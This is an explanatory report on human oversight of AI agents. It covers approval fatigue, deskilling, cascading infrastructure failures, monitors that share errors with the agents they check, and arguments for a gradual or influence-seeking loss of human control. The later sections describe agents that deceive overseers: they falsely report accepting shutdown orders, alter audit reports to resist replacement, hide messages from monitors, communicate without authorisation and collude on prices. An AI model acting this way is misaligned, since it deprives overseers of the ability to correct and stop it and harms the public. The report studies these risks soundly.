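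The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined what happened at four centres when experienced doctors worked without the software after it had become part of routine practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the figures:

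| | Three months before AI | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations in which the doctor found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured factors.

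But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. It compared two short periods in one country, which may have differed in patients, season or some trend unrelated to the software. Only 19 doctors took part. Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but grown used to waiting for the software's marker, and so searched less carefully without it. A reminder might correct that habit. Following the same doctors through several months without AI would help to distinguish such a habit from a loss of skill.

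*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, the report of a Norwegian trial designed to study the question, also describes the evidence as scarce. However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of only six doctors, found that trainees who had learned with AI later had better quality measures than those trained conventionally. This result is compatible with the Polish finding, because software that points out what beginners would miss could teach them to see it.

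### From plant operators to users of agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim that supervising an agent weakens the abilities that good supervision requires. They review other people's research and report no experiment of their own, and some steps in their argument have much better support than others.

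Mitchell and colleagues begin with the number of roles that one person must fill. A clinic manager who asks an agent to clear a backlog of referrals wants the backlog gone, but she must also approve the agent's steps, check its facts and foresee what could happen to patients. Many current products do work this way. Someone who wants a job finished could plausibly approve its steps too readily, but Mitchell and colleagues cite no experiment that isolates the effect of combining the roles.

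An agent also produces more than its supervisor can read, including plans, reasoning, tool calls and messages to other software. Inc. Russia reports that, according to Anthropic's study of its own staff, even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced in a day. Few organisations use agents this heavily, but the basic problem is obvious without a study. Programmers cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

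Approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, has the strongest support because of the test with 1,053 people. Anthropic's usage data are more ambiguous. Users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests, according to ITmedia, but most of those requests are probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests, so people seem able to exercise judgement when they have a substantial decision to consider.

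That judgement may still be less independent than it feels. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms with the help of a coding agent. For each of four decisions about method, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The agent could argue for its option, but only honestly, and the analysts did not know it had been assigned one. They chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

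Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. The agent's influence on the final recommendation was weaker and could have been due to chance. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not an error and the experiment did not measure automation bias in the strict sense. It does suggest that a hospital could record a human decision on every case even if the agent's leanings determined most of the close ones.

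The evidence that using agents erodes skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely on the colonoscopy research, developers' accounts of becoming less familiar with their code, and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this establishes that months of supervising an agent make someone worse at supervising it.

Training agents on user approval could create a feedback loop that makes oversight worse, though this proposal is conjecture. Developers commonly train language models on people's reactions, and they may count a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. A tired user tends to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. Training on such approvals may lead the agent to produce more summaries of this kind, which make the next user less careful. Parts of this have support, since people tend to prefer models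 that flatter them, but nobody has shown that a deployed agent has changed in this way. Developers could weaken the loop by checking approvals against an independent measure of whether the action was right. Agents might also learn which failures their overseers tend to overlook, but this too is speculative.

Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while the work is under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. The users who reject plans far more often than single requests may already have learned where their attention is most useful.

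### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions for a hospital, and 50 of them would harm a patient. A reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful decisions misses 5, while one who catches 40% misses 30. These catch rates are hypothetical.

The two reviewers would look almost the same in the hospital's approval records. If neither rejects a harmless decision, the careful one approves 9,955 decisions (99.55%) and the less careful one approves 9,980 (99.8%), although the less careful one lets through six times as much harm. A manager who judged them by speed might prefer the less careful reviewer.

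The same arithmetic gives a simple version of Bainbridge's irony. The number of harmful decisions that get through is

number of decisions × share that are harmful × share of those that the reviewer misses

With the careful reviewer, 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 5 harmful decisions get through. Now suppose the hospital buys a better agent, which makes only 10 harmful decisions in 10,000, and the reviewer, who now almost never sees a problem, catches only 40% of them. Then 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.6 = 6 get through, slightly more than before, even though the agent makes a fifth as many harmful decisions. If the reviewer still caught 60%, 4 would get through. A safer agent therefore helps only if the share of harmful decisions the reviewer misses grows by a smaller factor than the number of harmful decisions shrinks. Here the number shrinks fivefold, while the missed share grows sixfold in the first case,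 from 10% to 60%, and fourfold in the second, from 10% to 40%.

### Interrupting instead of approving

People may not need to approve every step. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. As users of its coding agent gain experience, they let it run without approvals about twice as often but also interrupt it more, though still in fewer than one turn in ten. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more critical, noting that experienced users grant much more freedom but do not intervene much more often.

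Counting interruptions cannot confirm either reading. Anthropic found that users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the data do not include a count of the harmful steps that users missed. Part of the rise in automatic approval may also reflect user preference, since the agent at the time required approval for each action by default.

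An agent can take on some of the oversight by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Anthropic's agent did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses help only when the agent detects its own uncertainty, so they would not catch an error such as confidently misreading a patient's weight.

Interrupting an agent can replace approving its actions in advance when the overseer can see a problem developing and has time to stop it before it causes harm. A programmer can watch an agent edit the wrong file and restore the old version. At a water plant, an operator might have half an hour to correct a chemical dose before the water leaves the tank, provided that a sensor reports the change and the operator is looking. An agent that opens a breaker cuts off the supply at once, so any human review has to happen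 beforehand.

### When people and automation do better together

Automation can improve people's work even when they oversee it poorly. The 46 physicians who were easily misled by citations still raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% by using the language model. Many of the 50 analysts who used the agent may have benefited too. They took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for 11 analysts who chose to work without one. Serious errors in method were made by 3 of the 50, compared with 6 of the 11. As Mediafax points out, however, the analysts who worked alone had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain these differences.

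Doctors working with an AI find it harder to outperform the AI alone than to outperform doctors working without it. *AI Consilium* describes randomised trials in which doctors with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone, including a 2026 trial that gave the AI's opinion both before and after the doctor's. An invented set of 100 cases shows why. Suppose the doctor and the AI are both right in 60 cases, only the AI is right in 20, only the doctor is right in 10, and neither is right in 10. The doctor alone would score 70 and the AI alone 80. A pair that always settled its disagreements correctly would score 90.

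If the doctor behaved like the 46 physicians did when the AI's answer came with a supporting citation, she would adopt 77% of the 20 answers that only the AI got right and keep 35% of the 10 that only she got right. The pair would score about 79, or 76 without citations. In both cases, the pair would do better than the doctor alone but slightly worse than the AI alone. To improve on the AI's performance, she has to recognise when she is right and the AI is wrong, which requires enough time and some information that the AI lacks.

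A person and an automated system work best together when each contributes something the other cannot. An automated insulin pump adjusts the dose every few minutes, which no patient could do all night, and the patient enters a meal before the sensor can detect it. In colonoscopy, the software checks every frame while the doctor moves the camera and decides what to remove. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports that, in a Danish trial of 795 patients, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of examinations with AI and 46.6% without. The gain was statistically significant only among doctors who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, so the software did not make up for a lack of expertise.

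*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites research suggesting that doctors gain more from a language model when they have had training in AI or work through a diagnosis with the model.

The Danish gain and the Polish loss could both be real. The two groups of patients differed, so both effects might not hold in the same hospital. If they did, AI would raise detection by 12.5 percentage points when it was running and lower it by 6 points when it was not. Patients as a whole would benefit if the software ran in at least about a third of examinations, but those examined during a breakdown would be worse off than if the hospital had never installed it.

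## How one failure spreads across connected systems

A clinic's agent that renews the wrong drug harms one patient, and the clinic can stop using it once somebody notices. Far more people suffer when a failure in one system brings down others, or when many organisations have the same fault at once. Three properties make this more likely:

- Tight coupling: one step follows another with no slack between them, such as spare time, stock or capacity, so a fault reaches the next step before anyone can stop it.
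- Common-cause failure: several components fail at the same time from one shared cause, such as a model or supplier that they all use.
- Feedback: each system reacts to what the others do, so a small change can grow as it passes between them.

If a hospital pharmacy receives each drug on the morning it is needed, one late lorry leaves patients without treatment, so the pharmacy is tightly coupled to its supplier. If a hundred hospitals order through the same AI model and an update makes it misread pack sizes, they all run short from a common cause, although no hospital has affected another. If each hospital's agent saw the others buying more and ordered extra in case stock ran out, this feedback could empty the shelves without a fault anywhere.

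Whether feedback dies out depends on how strongly each agent reacts. Suppose one hospital's agent orders 100 extra boxes of a drug, a second agent responds by ordering 80% as many, and the two keep responding to each other in the same way. The extra orders run 100, 80, 64 and so on, and their total never passes 100 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 500 boxes. If each agent instead orders 120% as many as the other just did, the orders run 100, 120, 144 and keep growing until the supplier runs out.

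### Coupling: the blackout of August 2003

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents in nuclear power, chemical plants, shipping and other technologies. He argued that serious accidents are to be expected in systems that are tightly coupled and also complex, in the sense that their parts interact in ways nobody planned. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need central control and drilled responses, and an organisation cannot easily have both. Later researchers replied that some organisations, including air traffic control, run such systems for years with few serious accidents.

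The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 shows how failures can spread through a connected power grid. According to the joint US-Canadian task force that investigated it, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working shortly after 2 p.m., and the operators did not realise. Between about 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and switched off, and each loss pushed more power onto the lines that remained. Another major line switched off just before 4:06. Within about seven minutes the failure had spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and some 50 million people lost power.

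For an hour, the operators might have kept the failure from spreading by cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron. After that, it spread too fast for anyone to respond in time. An AI agent could have helped during that hour by noticing that the alarms had stopped. It could also have made things worse, for example by moving power between lines based on out-of-date readings.

### A common cause: the CrowdStrike update

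On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a cyber-security company, sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million machines had crashed. Many could not restart normally, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026) reports that the update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices. Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and many English GP practices lost access to patients' records.

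The airlines and hospitals both failed because they had bought the same CrowdStrike product. The fault did not pass from one to the other, as load does when a power line is overloaded. Extra slack between them would not have helped, but releasing the update gradually would have, because CrowdStrike would have seen the first few crashes in time to stop. Less than 1% of all Windows computers were affected, so a supplier's market share can be a poor guide to how much depends on it.

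### Feedback: the Flash Crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then largely recovered. The two federal market regulators traced the fall to an investment fund's automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, when traders were already nervous. The fund's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

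High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. That raised the trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster, although there were no more real buyers than before. In one 14-second period the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to steady. The causes are still disputed, partly because US prosecutors later charged a London trader with misleading the market that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel.

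No AI agent caused any of these three failures, but a failure started by an agent would spread in the same way, because agents now work on the same kinds of network, computer and market. An overloaded power line, for example, will trip no matter what kind of software overloaded it. The cases are a weaker guide to how often agents would start such a failure. The fund's program could not check whether a price made sense. An agent might check and stop, or it might respond in a way that nobody had tested.

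### Two controllers with a shared weakness

Engineers guard against single failures by adding a backup. Suppose a pump has two controllers, and each fails once in every 1,000 occasions on which the pump needs it. If the failures are independent, both fail together with a probability of

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each controller's failures come from a shared cause, such as a bad update, that disables both. The shared failures occur once in 10,000 occasions, and each controller fails separately with a probability of 0.0009. The chance of losing both becomes

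0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001

or about once in 10,000, a hundred times more often than the first calculation suggested. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction, here a tenth, the beta factor.

A third controller of the same kind would barely help if the shared cause disabled all three. Reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would help much more, since the pump would then lose both controllers only about once in 91,000 occasions. Real backups often share something with the systems they back up. In September 2025, flights at Dallas's two main airports stopped for about five hours. American Airlines' chief operating officer said two cut cables had affected both the primary and secondary data paths, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*.

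An AI monitor can miss more errors when it shares the weaknesses of the AI it checks. Suppose a hospital's agent makes a harmful error once in 1,000 decisions and an AI monitor misses 1% of such errors. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the cause of the error, one harmful decision in 100,000 gets through. But suppose both use the same model, and in a tenth of the agent's errors the monitor makes the same mistake, such as misreading an abbreviation in a doctor's notes. The monitor then misses about 11% of the errors (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109), and one harmful decision in about 9,200 gets through. A hospital that tested the monitor on errors written by its own staff might still measure a catch rate of 99%, because those errors might not include the mistakes both AIs make.

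The shared fraction for a hospital's agents is unknown, but some evidence suggests it is not small. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors tended to be more similar between models from the same company, and between larger and more accurate models even when they came from different companies. Test questions differ from hospital decisions, and the 60% is not a beta factor because it leaves out how often both models are wrong at once. Still, the findings suggest that buying the monitor from another supplier would reduce shared errors but not eliminate them. A simple device that checks a dose against a fixed maximum would share far fewer of the agent's errors.

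Thapa and colleagues describe the same exposure across organisations. If someone tampers with a widely used model, its training data or its updates, unconnected hospitals and utilities can all inherit the fault. Sharing a model also has advantages. The supplier can correct every copy at once, and a small water company could hardly maintain two different models by itself.

### Machine speed and human review

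The security of critical infrastructure has traditionally assumed that decisions happen at a human pace, and Thapa and colleagues argue that advanced AI undermines this assumption. The number of actions an agent takes before a person stops it is

actions per minute × minutes to notice, understand and intervene

If an agent changes a setting every five seconds and an operator takes ten minutes to spot a problem and stop the agent, she has 120 changes to examine. Other systems may already have reacted to some of them.

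Understanding a failure can be the slowest part of responding to it. Thapa and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical transmission company. Someone tampers with a document that the company's AI assistant relies on, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. An operator who is short of time accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Other software then reuses the same false information, which delays containment.

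Thapa and colleagues would therefore judge such systems partly by the time between detecting a fault and containing it. They base this view on a review of earlier research and do not measure how often people intervene too late. The Flash Crash offers some support for their concern. It also offers some support for automatic pauses as a remedy, because the five-second pause took effect without waiting for a person. A power grid could not pause like this because it has to balance supply and demand continuously.

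### Agents that answer to different organisations

A hospital can switch off its own agent but not its supplier's. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much common authority there is over their agents.

| Arrangement | A hospital example | Who can act on a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The hospital's booking agent passes work to its billing agent | The hospital, which controls both |
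| Federated governance | Agents from hospitals and suppliers trade on a shared ordering platform | The members, under rules they have agreed |
| Open environment | The hospital's agent deals with unknown agents on the internet | No single organisation; it takes public infrastructure and collective action |

Reid and colleagues describe agents that evade monitoring by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and agents whose messages to one another drift into forms that people cannot read. Overseers may also receive more than they can deal with in time. At the largest scale, groups of agents could copy themselves, take over shared infrastructure or acquire abilities together that none has alone. Some of these failures are supported by much more evidence than others. Reid and colleagues distil existing research into a framework and acknowledge gaps in the evidence.

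Experiments have produced a milder failure of this kind. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language-model agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. If suppliers' agents raised a hospital's prices in this way, the hospital could audit its own purchasing agent and find nothing wrong.

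Agents may also be less separate than their operators believe. *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found unauthorised ways to communicate with one another during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that they did so because their training had rewarded communication. Even with that explanation, a hospital that relied on two agents as independent checks would still risk both failing from the same cause.

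### The outages of November 2026

Three large failures in the United States within five days raised the question of how well people can tell whether AI is to blame. Microsoft's email and office services failed on Thursday 12 November. On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide, and on Monday JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank, had trouble processing transactions. That evening Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said on television that a technology expert had suggested to him that AI programs were overwhelming older systems. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) points out that Mullin did not name the expert or offer technical evidence. Mullin also described the incidents as unrelated.

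Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect it had introduced in July. According to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026), Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because they mostly used older, less powerful servers. Two ordinary events then exposed it: traffic from Teams, the company's meeting software, moved onto the affected servers, and nearly 14% of capacity was out of service for an unrelated reason. As servers stopped responding, software redirected their traffic to healthy ones, which then overloaded too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers had failed.

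The servers had all three properties: they shared a defect, had too little spare capacity to absorb one another's load, and passed on more traffic each time one failed. Redirecting traffic is normally a safeguard, and barriers between groups of servers should have limited the damage, but they failed too. International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the main outage lasted almost 24 hours and affected hundreds of British hospitals, GP practices and community services, some of which cancelled operations or went back to paper records. Microsoft attributed it to "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI". A similar failure happened a year earlier, when a faulty configuration at Microsoft's cloud business disrupted Alaska Airlines, Heathrow's website and the bank NatWest, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*. Windows Central's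 *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft now plans to divide its network into smaller zones to limit how far a failure can spread.

The FAA's failure began at a remote radio site in Arkansas, where a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the agency's network, was replacing old equipment. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* describes the preliminary findings that Bryan Bedford, the FAA's head, gave Congress on 1 December. The technician had tried and failed to install the new device in October. When he returned, he did not know that the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault, and he forced the installation through. The device then flooded the network over a backup copper line. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that it made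 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, disrupting radio and radar data at 17 of the FAA's 22 main regional centres.

Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and controllers used them to safely land the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Stopping departures had freed some capacity by keeping more aircraft out of the sky. But The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* reports disruption to 1.5 million passengers over three days.

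The companies still disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router (devices that direct network traffic), according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). Cisco, which made one type, says L3Harris put the other type in the wrong part of the network, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. The maker of the other type says its device worked as L3Harris had configured it. None of these explanations involves AI, and officials had found no evidence that AI was involved, according to NDTV Profit's *One Router, Over 9,000 Canceled Flights* (2026). A router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor had disrupted air traffic in much the same way in November 2009, before language-model agents existed.

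JPMorgan blamed a software bug. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that an FBI official traced the problem to software the bank had released the same day, and transactions were back to normal by the evening. This failure spread much less than the other two. Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers* reports that other banks' customers saw delays only when they dealt with Chase.

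AI may still have contributed indirectly to the outages. AI tools now find security flaws much faster, and companies hurry to fix them before attackers can use them. Vicens and Anand (2026), in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages*, report that Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly installed fixes to the "banking outages" and to a separate failure at the National Security Agency, according to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation': AI played a key role in some outages*.

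This explanation fits some of the outages better than others. The FAA's technician was replacing a telephone line's equipment, not fixing a security flaw. Microsoft's defect came from a fix, but the company had rolled that fix out over several weeks, and it caused no trouble for three months. The explanation is most plausible for JPMorgan, though neither the bank nor the FBI official said whether Monday's release was a security fix. Even if it was, AI would have given people more changes to make, which is different from an agent making the change itself.

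An agent's part in a future outage could be harder to establish than a technician's. The FAA needed nearly three weeks to reach a preliminary explanation of one technician's work. The Transportation Secretary accused L3Harris of withholding its logs, but the company said it had provided all of them. If an agent had installed the device, investigators would also have needed the agent's instructions, the information it had read and a record of which account had made each change.

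## Whether delegation could end in a lasting loss of human control

The outages of November 2026 ended within days because people could still find each fault and repair it. Some AI researchers argue that people may not always be able to do this. They fear that organisations will hand so much work to AI agents that people can neither correct the agents nor manage without them, and that the systems supplying power or medical care will then permanently stop serving the public. Nothing like this has happened. Researchers who think it could are extrapolating from several trends, some of which have much better evidence than others.

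### What counts as a loss of control

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on AI agents, in September 2026. The panel's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The definition sets no minimum duration, so it includes temporary losses, such as a hospital being unable to stop its ordering agent for one afternoon.

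The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and 91 other authors, is an evidence review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in England. It defines loss of control more narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, current systems lack the abilities this would take but are improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously, and experts disagree about how likely it is.

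That report appeared in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, wrote its brief after the attack and still did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The panel added that this uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for a lasting loss of control through delegation can be set out as follows:

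1. Cost and competition lead organisations to delegate more and more essential work to agents.
2. People become less able to oversee the agents and to run the fallback, the manual or simpler way of working without them.
3. Withdrawing the agents becomes too costly.
4. The agents' aims or errors diverge from what people need, in many places at once.

If all four hold, essential systems could stop serving people, and people could be unable to recover them.

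Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four a chance of 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. At 50% each, the result is 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06. People who disagree moderately about each premise can therefore disagree a lot about the conclusion.

Published estimates vary widely. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Hindustan Times. *'Warning shots' for AI*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives 1 to 10 years as the period in which loss of control could cause a global catastrophe. These are personal or institutional judgements about AI in general, and neither includes a separate figure for catastrophe caused by delegation.

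### A gradual version in which no agent seeks power

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described two ways AI could go badly wrong. In the slower one, the trouble comes from goals that are easy to measure. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging reports, and software that tries a vast number of strategies will find whichever improves the figure. People correct the measures until the corrections become too complicated for them, then delegate that job too and judge it by another simple measure. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer.

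In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain why institutions might let people lose control. People influence institutions by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they depend on them. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does more than voting to keep states responsive, and they point to countries that live on oil revenue and answer less to their citizens. If AI agents did most of the work, an institution could neglect people without collapsing.

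A lasting loss of human control over a power grid might begin with a company that judges its dispatch agents by the cost of power and the average minutes of lost supply. The agents could improve the average by restoring power to cities before remote villages. If the company corrected the measure, the agents could begin to save money at the expense of something else that nobody measures, such as the condition of equipment that would not fail for 20 years. The engineers who would have noticed might already have retired. If data centres bought most of the power by then and had no complaints, the company would have little reason to worry about households.

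A health service might judge its agents by waiting times and patient surveys. The agents could shorten the queue by directing people with vague, long-lasting symptoms to a chatbot. Survey scores might even rise, because the chatbot is always available and agreeable, but neither measure would include undiagnosed illnesses.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but no longer decide much, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The villages without power would be closer to absolute disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds a trigger to the gradual account. Many small disruptions weaken society's resilience until one critical event causes a catastrophe. For example, a grid whose equipment had been neglected for years might work acceptably until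 an unusually cold winter.

### A version in which agents use authority they already hold

In Christiano's other account, AI systems try to gain influence. Developers train a model by keeping whatever behaviour scores well. A model that sought influence for its own ends would also score well, because good work would earn it more responsibility. Training might therefore fail to distinguish such a model from one that simply does what people want. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking models, but he found it very plausible that it would do so by default.

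In this version, the agents behave well as long as people could replace them. Their incentives change once people could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Christiano thought the agents would probably stop behaving well during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because recovery would first become impossible then.

Agents might run a power grid well for years, by which time the company could no longer operate the network by hand. If a storm then brought down several lines, the control room might order the agents to cut supply to the data centre they run on. The screens could show that the agents had accepted the order while the load stayed the same. In a health service, agents that manage staffing, drug orders and records could alter the reports that auditors read, so that every plan to replace the agents appeared dangerous to patients. They could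 do this using credentials that the service had given them.

Better measures help more in the gradual version, where the agents pursue whatever people measure. An agent seeking influence would treat a new test as one more thing to pass. Christiano warned that if people give more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain influence.

### Whether competition will spread delegation

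Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to firms that do not. An AI system can work around the clock, and copying it costs far less than training another specialist. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that mostly do not apply to software.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the main case against rapid delegation. They argue that AI spreads only as fast as people and organisations change, which is much more slowly than models improve, and that it spreads slowest where mistakes can kill. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. They also dispute that competition rewards carelessness,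 because self-driving car companies with poor safety records have tended to fall behind.

Much of the evidence on current adoption fits their view. Most data-centre operators would not let AI change equipment settings, and the share who would has fallen. After the incidents of 2026, several US banks were reportedly restricting what their own agents can access. Many utilities, such as water companies, have no local competitors, so the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe affects them less than it affects ordinary firms. Staff shortages may give utilities a stronger reason to delegate than competition does.

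*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. A serious accident, a recession or a law could slow it.

Slow adoption gives people longer to notice problems, but it does not refute the premise, because a gradual loss of control could take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that adoption will be slow in operating theatres and grid control rooms over the next few years. They are less convincing about work that looks administrative, such as managing a hospital's servers, where organisations can delegate control of an essential service without treating it as a safety decision.

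### Whether people will lose the ability to take over

Of the four premises, the decline of oversight has the most direct experimental support. People miss rare dangers in long series of approvals and accept wrong advice from machines, though the evidence that they lose skill is weaker. Kulveit and colleagues describe another way skill could disappear, before any agent takes over the work. If students expect machines to read scans in ten years, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals will have less reason to pay for the training. The resulting shortage then gives hospitals a reason to buy the machines. A hospital could lose the radiologists it would fall back on this way even if the software proved disappointing.

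The number of agents also matters. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with an audience member that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems when there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each.

The decline is not inevitable. Airlines make pilots practise engine failures in simulators, although most will never have one in flight, and a regulator could require the same of grid operators. Hospital staff and air traffic controllers coped when their systems failed in November 2026, but they already did the work by hand, or something close to it, as part of their normal jobs. The same failure after ten years of delegation would be a fairer test of whether people could still take over.

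AI could also strengthen oversight. Carl Shulman, a researcher who replied to Christiano's essay, expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it at once to build better-aligned AI and to undo earlier harms. That would help a hospital whose staff could no longer review an agent's work unaided. But the staff would then depend on a second system to judge the first, and both systems might miss the same errors.

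### Whether withdrawal will become too costly

Suppose a health service's agents renew 10,000 prescriptions a day. Doing this by hand would take 100 doctors, each renewing 100 a day, but the service has kept only 20. An auditor finds that the agents wrongly renew one prescription in 1,000, or 10 a day. If the service switches the agents off, the doctors can renew only 2,000 prescriptions a day, and 8,000 patients a day are left waiting. A manager who compares the two harms will leave the agents running, and would do so even if the error rate were several times higher. The service could have avoided this choice by keeping more doctors.

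Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that delegation on a vast scale would be like hiring 100 billion employees. He said people would have no other way to get the work done, and almost all the workers would be AI systems that did not want the change reversed. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that rules alone can prevent such a loss of control. The more value a restriction gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and a country that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind one that did not. They therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

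Societies have given up essential technology at great expense, though. By May 2012, after the Fukushima accident, Japan had shut down all its nuclear reactors, which had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. It burned more imported gas and oil and asked people to use less power. Japan could do this because it still had other power stations and people who knew how to run them. Its experience shows that the cost of giving up a technology depends heavily on what is available to replace it.

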